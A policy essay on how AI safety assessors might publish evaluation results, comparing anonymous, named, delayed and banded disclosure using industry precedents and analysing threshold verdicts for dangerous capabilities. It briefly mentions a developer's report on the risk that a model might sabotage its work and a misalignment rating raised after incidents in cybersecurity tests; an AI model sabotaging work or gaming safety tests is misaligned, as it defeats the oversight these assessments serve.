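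An anonymous report stops the unraveling because the assessor, not the developer, has left out the name. Readers can't hold the omission against any particular company, so each of the five looks like a 50. This lasts only if the developers also keep their scores private. If their contracts let them publish their own results, and the assessor will confirm them, the developer with 90 can claim its score and the process starts again. Readers can cross each claimed score off the anonymous list until only the worst is left. A weak developer therefore has good reason to ask for a clause forbidding such claims, which a strong developer has good reason to oppose.

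### A reputation that belongs to the whole industry

A bad result published without a company's name can harm every company in the industry, including the careful ones. The chemical industry's reputation suffered in this way in the 1980s, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry in the US fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

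A shared reputation encourages free-riding. Suppose better safeguards would cost one AI developer $10 million and would increase public trust in the industry by an amount worth $25 million, spread evenly over five developers. The developer that pays would get back only $5 million, so it has no commercial reason to act, although the industry would gain. If readers could see which developer had made the improvement, and that developer kept $15 million of the benefit, the investment would be profitable. Publishing names also gives developers more reason to avoid failures, because a careless developer no longer shares the blame with the other four.

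Companies can also respond to a shared reputation by regulating themselves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that weak performers may join such a scheme to deflect scrutiny, or join and then do little. Other companies may stay out because, as Nash observes, they can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

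### Chemical companies under a common label

The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its main trade association adopted in the late 1980s and made a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

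King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference. They studied 3,606 manufacturing plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to a federal inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox were more confident that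 the programme had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed their improvement.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully point to progress across the industry. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while the rate of improvement among members hardly changed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to non-members.

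Later studies accounted more carefully for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used factors, such as the characteristics of a company's other plants, that made the company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at a given plant. They estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

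That figure depends on the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution on some measures. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation made accidents less likely. Accidents are harder to hide than routine emissions and can destroy the company's own plant, which might explain the difference.

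From 2005 the association required its members to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, with the same title as the 2019 paper, explains that certification requires a company to have a system for setting and checking its goals but does not set the level of pollution it must reach. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures while its safeguards remained weak.

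These studies don't cleanly test the effect of anonymity, because anyone could look up a plant's emissions in the federal inventory, and the association later also required members to publish environmental information. Publishing named figures was evidently not enough to make members outperform other companies. The studies do show that companies with very different levels of performance can share a label. The shared label may still protect the industry. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

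### Hospitals with public, private or no reports

A study of hospitals in Wisconsin comes closer to comparing named publication with confidential feedback. In 2001 an employers' cooperative published *QualityCounts*, which rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and listed them by name, with the best at the top. The cooperative put the report in the local newspaper, and employers sent it to workers' homes.

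Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly divided the state's other general hospitals into two groups for *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). Hospitals in one group received private reports on their own performance, and those in the other received nothing. About nine months later, the researchers asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. Their later paper, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), examined how the hospitals had performed after two years and found the clearest results in obstetrics.

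| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of obstetric improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals that still scored worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | Two thirds of 15 | Almost two thirds of 12 |

The hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public report, but they were much less likely to act on them. This suggests that publicity itself prompted hospitals to act.

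The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers did not assign hospitals to the public report at random, and those hospitals all came from one region. They were similar to the others in size and earlier performance, but the cooperative's previous work might have made them more willing to improve. An analysis that adjusted for hospital size found no significant difference between the public and private groups. The difference became significant only when the researchers left out one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. They made that exclusion after seeing the results, so it is a poor basis for a firm conclusion. In both versions of the analysis, hospitals with private reports improved more than those with none, so confidential feedback may be useful by itself.

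Hospitals in the public report did not lose patients to better-rated rivals. Local doctors mostly worked with a single hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals might have had to change doctors too. Only 10% of the people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital within two years. But people exposed to it were better able to name a lower-rated hospital: 63% could soon after publication and 46% could two years later, compared with 40% of those surveyed before publication. Hibbard and colleagues concluded that the hospitals were probably protecting their reputations rather than their market share.

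The Wisconsin study had no group of hospitals whose results were published without names, which is the arrangement most like AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer in such a report gets private feedback and sees how its rivals did, without being publicly named. The Wisconsin results suggest that anonymous publication is better than no feedback and perhaps worse than naming, but nobody has tested this directly.

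### Naming one employer to influence the others

Publishing one company's name may also change how others behave. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers about workplaces with serious safety violations if the penalties came to at least $40,000 (Johnson 2022).

The threshold created a natural experiment, because a workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how a press release affected other workplaces, and found that they complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Duke University, where Johnson works, puts the improvement at 73%.

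In *Regulation by Shaming*, an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) distinguishes the effect on the company named from the effect on others that want to avoid the same publicity. The second effect explains how one press release could achieve so much, because many employers could read it and imagine being named in the next one. Johnson's evidence suggests that they feared costly reactions from workers. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make such press releases less effective.

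OSHA named only the worst offenders, so it didn't need to rank everyone. An AI assessor could similarly name a developer only if its result crossed a threshold announced in advance. But a developer that narrowly avoided crossing the threshold would stay anonymous, even if its result was almost the same as that of a developer that was named.

### What assessors risk by naming companies

Some people give an assessor information only because they expect anonymity. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

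The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Many pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets other conditions.

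The arrangement protects people who volunteer facts that an inspector might never find. An AI assessor is in much the same position if it relies on engineers to describe near misses, or on a company's account of how it uses its models. It depends less on candour if it can run a test itself, so the case for anonymity is stronger for voluntary incident reports than for scores on a model the assessor can test in its own laboratory. Protecting an employee who reported a failure doesn't always require hiding the company, although in a small team the company's name may be enough to identify the employee.

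Companies may also refuse to take part. None of the three bodies of research can show how often this would happen, because the companies had little choice about whether their data was collected. Chemical plants had to report their emissions, Wisconsin already collected the hospital records, and OSHA inspects workplaces under its legal powers. Readers can't tell whether a developer refused to hide poor results, or might have refused because it distrusts the test or fears losing trade secrets. This makes it harder to treat refusal as a bad sign, as in theory they should treat both refusal and silence. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) found that disputes between hospitals and employers, including over whether to publish at all, had limited the impact of some report cards in the eleven communities they examined.

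A named comparison can also be unfair. Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths, so *QualityCounts* adjusted its figures for risk, but hospitals still criticised the adjustment as opaque. Staff rated the validity of the data on a five-point scale, averaging 2.1 at hospitals in the public report and 2.6 at hospitals with private reports. Within the public group, the hospitals with the lowest obstetric scores were the most critical, and although they had an obvious motive, their objections may still have been valid.

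King and Lenox could adjust for such differences because they had data on thousands of plants, enough to estimate normal emissions for each size and type. With five AI developers, an assessor can't estimate a normal score for a coding agent with a million business users, or for an open-weight model that anyone can modify. The assessor has to explain the differences in words, and a reader who sees a ranked list may skip the explanation.

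Publishing names can even penalize companies for counting honestly. King and Lenox mention that Responsible Care members might have appeared to pollute more partly because they measured their emissions more carefully. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them. If an assessor published both counts by name, the careful developer would look worse, and both developers would have a reason to monitor less.

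Companies can improve a published measure without improving anything else. When Hibbard and colleagues asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, 15% expected only changes in how they coded their records to raise them. The best-known evidence of more harmful gaming comes from heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. In a 2003 study, Dranove and three other economists concluded that providers responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, and found that outcomes were worse overall, especially for the sickest. An AI developer could similarly train its safeguards to block the kinds of attack in a published test and neglect others. Anonymous scores also tempt companies to do this to some extent, since they still see their own results, but a public ranking makes success on the test more valuable.

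### NASA's survey of airline pilots

NASA also ran a survey that became a warning about withholding results to protect an industry. Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows what proportion of pilots report it. So between 2001 and 2004, NASA's contractor telephoned more than 20,000 pilots, promised them confidentiality, and asked how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes and near-collisions.

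NASA did not publish the survey results. The Associated Press spent more than a year trying to obtain them, and in 2007 a senior NASA official refused to release them, saying the data could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported that, according to a person familiar with the survey, pilots had described some kinds of event at least twice as often as other government systems had recorded. Members of Congress objected to the secrecy. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told them that the agency should not have given that reason and promised to release what he could without identifying pilots.

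On 31 December 2007 NASA published thousands of pages of survey answers. It had removed or altered details that might have identified a pilot, and the format made the data hard to analyse. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against using the public data for the survey's purpose, which was to measure how often events occurred and whether they were becoming more common. The alterations were only part of the problem, because the committee also found faults in the survey itself, including implausible answers.

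NASA had promised the pilots confidentiality and had good reason to keep that promise, but it had no comparable reason to shield airlines from bad news about aviation as a whole. Mentioning the airlines' commercial welfare made its legitimate concern for the pilots look like an excuse. An AI assessor can avoid this by writing down, before it collects any data, whom each protection is for and which results it will publish regardless. NASA's protected version also failed to answer the question, so an assessor should test early whether its own will.

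### Naming companies only to one another

Some assessors reveal names to a closed group. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects and rates each plant but does not publish the ratings. In a 1994 book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting where its president showed chief executives one another's ratings. Executives with poor ratings faced colleagues who knew that another serious accident could threaten all their plants.

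According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They point out that INPO had advantages Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer members, and regulation limited economic competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that ignored its peers. INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission then inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown.

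The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on embarrassment in closed meetings, which the industry's trade association considered its most effective form of pressure. But the programme's members did not outperform other companies on emissions, so embarrassment without an outside enforcer was evidently not enough. Competition law also often limits how far members of an industry can penalise one another.

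INPO also gave the commission its analyses of safety-related events at the plants, on the understanding that the commission would not release them without INPO's consent. A campaign group sued for access. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally release, so the public had to trust INPO and the commission.

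A closed ranking would be riskier for AI developers, because their rivals are the readers best able to exploit the details. An assessor could show each company its own score and rank without showing how each rival ranked. In a group of five, though, the companies in first and last place would still know whether each rival ranked above or below them, and executives might share their results with each other. The assessor could instead tell the whole group only which company was last. This would put pressure on the company that needs it most while revealing little about its technology. But governments and customers would remain uninformed unless the assessor, like INPO, could report a persistent problem to a regulator.

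### Naming companies after a delay

Banks that need cash can borrow from the discount window of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which waits about two years before naming some borrowers. If depositors learn that a bank has borrowed, they may conclude that it is in trouble and withdraw their money, which can turn a temporary shortage into a crisis. In 1932, newspapers printed lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from a government lender, and the named banks lost deposits relative to borrowers that were not named.

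For decades the Federal Reserve kept the names of discount-window borrowers secret. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required it to publish each loan's borrower, amount and terms after about two years. By then depositors have little reason to panic, but researchers and legislators can still check who received public support. Borrowing carries some stigma even with the delay, and banks remain reluctant to use the window, partly because they fear the market will find out before the names are published.

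Immediate publicity about a loan could ruin a sound bank, whereas an AI model that fails a test of its safeguards does have weak safeguards, and the people who rely on them would benefit from knowing at once. Delaying publication is useful mainly while the developer repairs the weakness, which may take weeks or months. A two-year delay would be hard to justify on this ground, and the result would come too late to help customers choose a supplier.

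Naming developers later can still affect their decisions now if they know the date in advance and can't postpone it. Hibbard and colleagues thought hospitals respond partly because they expect another public report within a year or two. An assessor could create the same expectation by announcing that it will retest the safeguards and publish the old and new results together, with developers' names. Developers would then get credit for fixing the problem before the retest, and would have two bad results to explain if they did nothing.

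### What could carry over to AI developers

The finding about reputation probably applies best to AI. Hospitals tried to improve although patients weren't leaving, and AI developers also depend on people other than customers, such as the researchers they recruit and the governments that regulate them. Johnson's evidence that employers feared their workers' reactions supports the comparison, since skilled AI staff can change employers fairly easily and some may not want to work for a company with a poor safety record. But this evidence supports only a guess about the direction of the effect, because results from eight low-scoring maternity units can't show how much a named result would change a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

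The figure of 210 inspections doesn't apply to AI developers. OSHA's press releases worked by alarming a large number of employers that had little contact with inspectors. If an assessor already tests all five leading AI developers, there is no such group to alarm. Naming one developer might encourage the other four to improve, or it might convince them to share less with the assessor.

Responsible Care's results are a reason to be wary of reports that praise a group. If an assessor writes that all the developers in a voluntary scheme have completed a safety assessment, the weakest developer can quote that sentence as easily as the strongest. The assessor can reduce this risk by stating how many developers met each requirement, even if it can't name them.

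The unknown effect of naming on participation matters most for an assessor that needs developers' consent. Such an assessor risks little by naming open-weight models, which it can test without permission. For confidential evidence, it has to agree the rules before any developer sees its score. A reasonable first step would be to publish which companies were invited and which accepted, and to let each participant release its own confirmed result. Strong performers could then identify themselves, and readers could ask the others why they hadn't. If a law required testing, developers could not refuse, and the hospital and workplace studies would be a better guide to what naming might achieve.

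## Reporting a threshold verdict or a band instead of a score

An assessor can name a developer while keeping its score confidential by publishing only a threshold verdict or a band. AI developers already report many of their own safety results this way, including some of the most serious results of 2026.

### Six substitutes for a score

Suppose a model scores 48 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the assessor has set a threshold of 50. The assessor could report the result in any of these forms:

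| Form | Example | What readers can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Below the threshold" | The score is under 50 |
| Level | "Level 2 of 4" | The score is 25 to 49, if the limits of each level are public |
| Band | "40 to 49" | The score is in that range |
| Rounded figure | "About 50" | The score is 45 to 54 |
| Comparison with people | "Below the average expert" | The score is under 62, if readers know that experts average 62 |
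| "Cannot rule out" | "We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" | The score is close to 50, or the test is imprecise |

A level is a named band that usually carries consequences, such as a duty to strengthen safeguards. When a model scores just below a threshold of 50, rounding is the most misleading way to report the result, because "about 50" suggests that the model reached the threshold.

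A comparison with people depends on which people the assessor chose. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these people know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. A model that can do "eight-hour tasks" can therefore do tasks that take a newcomer eight hours, which an established employee might finish much sooner.

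### Capability levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes High and Critical levels for hacking ability. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

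OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firm verdict that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that designation. The earlier wording let OpenAI warn the public more than three weeks before it was sure.

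OpenAI based the verdict on both scores and expert judgment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks.

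This is far more informative than the word "Critical" alone, but readers still can't work out the verdict for themselves. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. The either-or wording also leaves some doubt about what Astra can do. OpenAI's plain-language explanation matches the first condition and omits the second.

Anthropic's two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This is a decision about safeguards, so readers can't tell from it how sure Anthropic is that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

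Anthropic reached the CB-2 verdict partly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had used similar reasoning, concluding that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, finds such reasoning sensible for another model in the series, but objects that the tests of autonomy are too easy for current models and that Anthropic is "going on vibes".

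Comparisons between models are quick and reveal little of the confidential evidence, but small differences can add up. If ten successive models each score three points higher than the one before, the tenth scores 27 points higher than the first. An assessor that relies on comparisons should compare each new model with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor.

Anthropic also judged that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and said external testing was consistent with this. One external tester, METR (2026), had access to the model for ten business days and examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's findings are evidence on a related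 question, and the threshold verdict is Anthropic's own.

### When the test runs out

Some published ranges look like disclosure control but have a different cause. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours". A 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

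METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the results don't show where that point is. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It wasn't withholding a more precise figure. It publishes its raw data and analysis code, and its policy is to release an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure.

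The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even "at least 16 hours" is not certain. An interval like this describes how unsure METR is about the true value, and a government that wanted a more precise figure would have to wait for tests on harder tasks. A band used for disclosure control covers a score that the assessor knows exactly and has chosen not to publish, so a government with the right permissions could ask for it.

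An assessor that publishes "above 16 hours" should say whether it is withholding the exact figure or doesn't have one. Either way, the description can hide a trend, since successive models with horizons of 17 and 50 hours would both be reported as "above 16 hours". Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has a similar problem, because a more capable model could not score higher.

### How much information a verdict loses

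Suppose a developer's models score 20, 35, 48 and 52 in four successive years. Against a threshold of 50, the verdicts are no, no, no and yes. Readers see no change over the first three years, when the score rose by 28 points, and then a large change when it rose by 4.

Statisticians can measure how much information the verdicts keep about a large group of scores by squaring the correlation between the verdicts and the scores. The result is 100% if the verdicts preserve everything about how the scores vary and 0% if they preserve nothing. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is the median. If each score is measured in standard deviations from the mean, and a "yes" counts as +1 and a "no" as −1, the correlation equals the average distance of a score from the mean, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Squaring it gives 2/π, so the verdicts keep about 64% of the information.

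A researcher who already knew how widely the scores were spread would need verdicts on about 157 models to estimate the average score as precisely as with 100 exact scores.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are rarely at the median, because assessors set them to catch exceptional models. If p is the proportion of scores above the threshold and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, the verdicts keep h²/(p(1 − p)) of the information in the scores. That is about 44% for a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, which 16% of models exceed, but only 13% for a threshold two standard deviations above, which about 2% exceed.

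Bands preserve much more of the information in a score than a threshold verdict does. If each band contains an equal share of the scores, three bands keep about 79% of the information, four keep 86% and five keep 90%. These percentages assume a large group with normally distributed scores, so they are only a rough guide for a handful of AI developers. Still, an assessor who adds one or two categories to a verdict can probably recover much of the information it loses.

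### Wrong verdicts near the threshold

A test score is an estimate, and even a small error can change the verdict on a model close to the threshold. A test of 280 independent questions has a standard error of about 3 points for a model that gets half of them right. If the threshold is 50, a model whose true score is 48 has about a 25% chance of scoring 50 or more, and a model whose true score is 52 has the same chance of scoring below 50. An assessor who tested both would have about a 6% chance of clearing the more dangerous model and not the other.

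Retesting can make this worse. If a developer could run the test three times independently and submit the lowest score, the model with a true score of 52 would have a 58% chance of getting a "no". The assessor should therefore decide in advance how many times to run the test and how to combine the results.

To deal with such errors, an assessor could give a verdict of "cannot rule out" whenever the score doesn't allow 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. With a standard error of 3 points, that would apply to any score above about 45, so the model that scored 48 would get this verdict and the one that scored 35 would not. But if the test had only 17 questions, its standard error would be about 12 points, and the model that scored 35 would get the same verdict. Readers need to know how precise the test was to tell whether the verdict reflects a worrying model or a poor test.

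The wording also determines whether uncertainty counts in the model's favor. An assessor that reports a crossing only when it is 95% confident would need a score of about 55. It would then report a model that scored 48 as "not shown to have crossed", which sounds much more reassuring than "cannot rule out" although the evidence is the same. For severe risks, the more cautious "cannot rule out" seems preferable, but it will sometimes impose burdensome safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

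Developers' verdicts also depend on more than whether a score exceeds a number. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, points out that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental setup, exceeding that task's threshold of 100-fold. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff and qualitative impressions. The company may well have been right, since a single task is weak evidence that a model can replace a researcher. But a reader who saw only the verdict would not have known that the model had exceeded the task's threshold.

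Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Along with the verdict, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### Locating a score from repeated verdicts

A single verdict reveals little about a score, but several verdicts at different thresholds can reveal it almost exactly. The quickest method is to halve the remaining range each time. Suppose the secret score is 67:

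| Threshold | Is the score above it? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | No | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | Yes | 62.5 to 75 |
| 68.75 | No | 62.5 to 68.75 |
| 65.625 | Yes | 65.625 to 68.75 |

If a rival can choose each threshold, five answers narrow a 100-point range to about 3 points, and two more narrow it to less than one. An assessor wouldn't knowingly allow this, but it might answer a series of questions from legislators or member governments. It can avoid this by fixing a short list of thresholds and refusing to answer questions about any others.

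Readers can also narrow down a score by combining bands from separate publications. If one regulator reports that a score is between 40 and 60 and another puts the same score between 50 and 70, readers know that it is between 50 and 60. Assessors that share evidence therefore need to agree on the limits of their bands. The overlap is less reliable if each body ran its own test, since the two scores could differ.

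A change of verdict also reveals more than a verdict that stays the same. If a rival knows that a developer's models rarely improve by more than 5 points between releases, it can infer that the first model above a threshold of 50 probably scored no more than 55, and that the previous model probably scored at least 45.

A band doesn't hide the score if the assessor centres it on the score, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the midpoint. A band of 43 to 53, for example, reveals a score of 48. The assessor therefore has to set the limits before it sees the score.

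### Who sets the threshold, and whether it can move

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own thresholds and decide when a model has crossed one. They know their models better than anyone else and can revise a definition quickly when they learn about a new danger. But deciding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product or require expensive safeguards, so they also have a commercial reason to decide that it hasn't. An outside assessor has less of this incentive, but may know less about the model and depend on the developer for access.

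Developers can give outsiders some influence without handing over the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This helps outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, but Anthropic still sets the thresholds.

People also disagree about whether a threshold should be public. A secret threshold reveals less about the score, and a developer can't train its model to score just below it. But readers then can't tell what "below the threshold" means, and the assessor could raise the threshold without anyone noticing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

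The hardest question is when a threshold may change. A fixed threshold may become outdated as researchers learn more about a threat, or turn out to be ambiguous. But if the assessor in the four-year example raised its threshold from 50 to 55 before the last test, all four verdicts would be no. Readers might think nothing had changed, even though the model would have crossed the original threshold.

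Anthropic's policy has changed often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several changes to the policy since 2025 affected what a verdict means:

- In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. Anthropic had previously counted a model as crossing it if the model could either fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. These became separate thresholds.
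- In April 2026 it clarified a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall.
- In May 2026 it revised the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises the old version as concerning help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, a model must be able to take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

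The April clarification could change the verdict. If AI made researchers twice as productive but they still had to wait for computing power to run experiments, progress might speed up by much less than a factor of two. The model would then cross the threshold on one reading but not the other.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic describes the CB-2 change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. But the new definition, as summarised there, looks harder to meet, because a model might help an expert team considerably without being able to replace the world's best specialists. The change makes earlier and later verdicts harder to compare. It took effect two days before the date on the Opus 4.8 system card, but that timing is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to get a particular verdict.

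Anthropic logs these changes publicly and, for most recent versions, provides a marked-up copy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on its updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers can learn from a change log that a threshold's definition has changed, but not whether the latest model would have crossed the old threshold.

An assessor can answer that question by giving verdicts under both definitions for at least one model. In the numerical example, where the model scored 52, the assessor would report that the score was above the old threshold of 50 and below the new one of 55. This preserves the trend but tells readers that the score lies within a 5-point range, so the assessor has to decide whether protecting the developer's secrecy matters more than keeping the record comparable.

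OpenAI (2026) did something similar when it updated some of its alignment tests after releasing Astra. It noted the change in the main report and added Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix.

### Designs that keep a trend visible

An assessor can show progress towards a threshold without publishing exact scores, but some designs reveal far more than others. The table applies five of them to the yearly scores of 20, 35, 48 and 52:

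| Design | Published results | What readers see | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict at 50 | No, no, no, yes | The crossing, with no warning | Which side of 50 each score is on |
| Fixed 25-point bands | 0–24, 25–49, 25–49, 50–74 | Some of the rise, but not the change from 35 to 48 | Each score to within 25 points |
| Verdict at 50 with a warning line at 40 | Below, below, warning, above | The model approaching the threshold a year before it crosses | That the third score is between 40 and 49 |
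| Exact distance to the threshold | 30 below, 15 below, 2 below, 2 above | The whole trend | Every exact score, if the threshold is public |
| Direction of change | Up, up, up after the first year | Whether scores are rising, but not how close they are to 50 | The order of the scores |

Bands show a trend only if their limits stay the same. If the assessor replaced the 25–49 band with a 35–59 band, a model could appear to move up even though its score hadn't changed. Anyone who knew that the same score had been reported in both bands could also work out that it was between 35 and 49. The threshold should be one of the limits. If the threshold is 50, for example, readers can't tell which side of it a model in a 40–59 band is on.

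Readers can work out a score from its distance to a public threshold. If the threshold is secret, they can calculate only how much the score changed between reports. The assessor can instead give the distance in broad categories, which amounts to using bands.

Distance is also hard to define when the threshold is a description instead of a number. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin related to the scale of training. In October 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin confidently. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under the existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording leaves room for judgment, but readers can't tell from it whether the margin is shrinking.

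Reporting only the direction of change reveals the least, but it is sensitive to measurement error. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2. The rise from 48 to 52 is smaller than that, so a careful assessor would report "no clear change" in the same year that the verdict changed from no to yes. Readers may find this confusing, but both statements are correct, and together they show that the new verdict doesn't reflect a sudden leap.

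A reported change in risk can also reflect the assessor becoming less certain. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only that the rating had risen might assume that the new models had behaved worse than earlier ones.

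For most dangerous capabilities, a verdict with a warning line is probably the best compromise. It gives governments time to prepare, and it reveals a score to within 10 points only when the model is close enough to the threshold for that to matter. The assessor could require developers to agree in advance that it will publish the exact score of any model that crosses the threshold. That would give the public more detail about the most dangerous models, but a developer whose model scored 52 would have even more reason to dispute the result.

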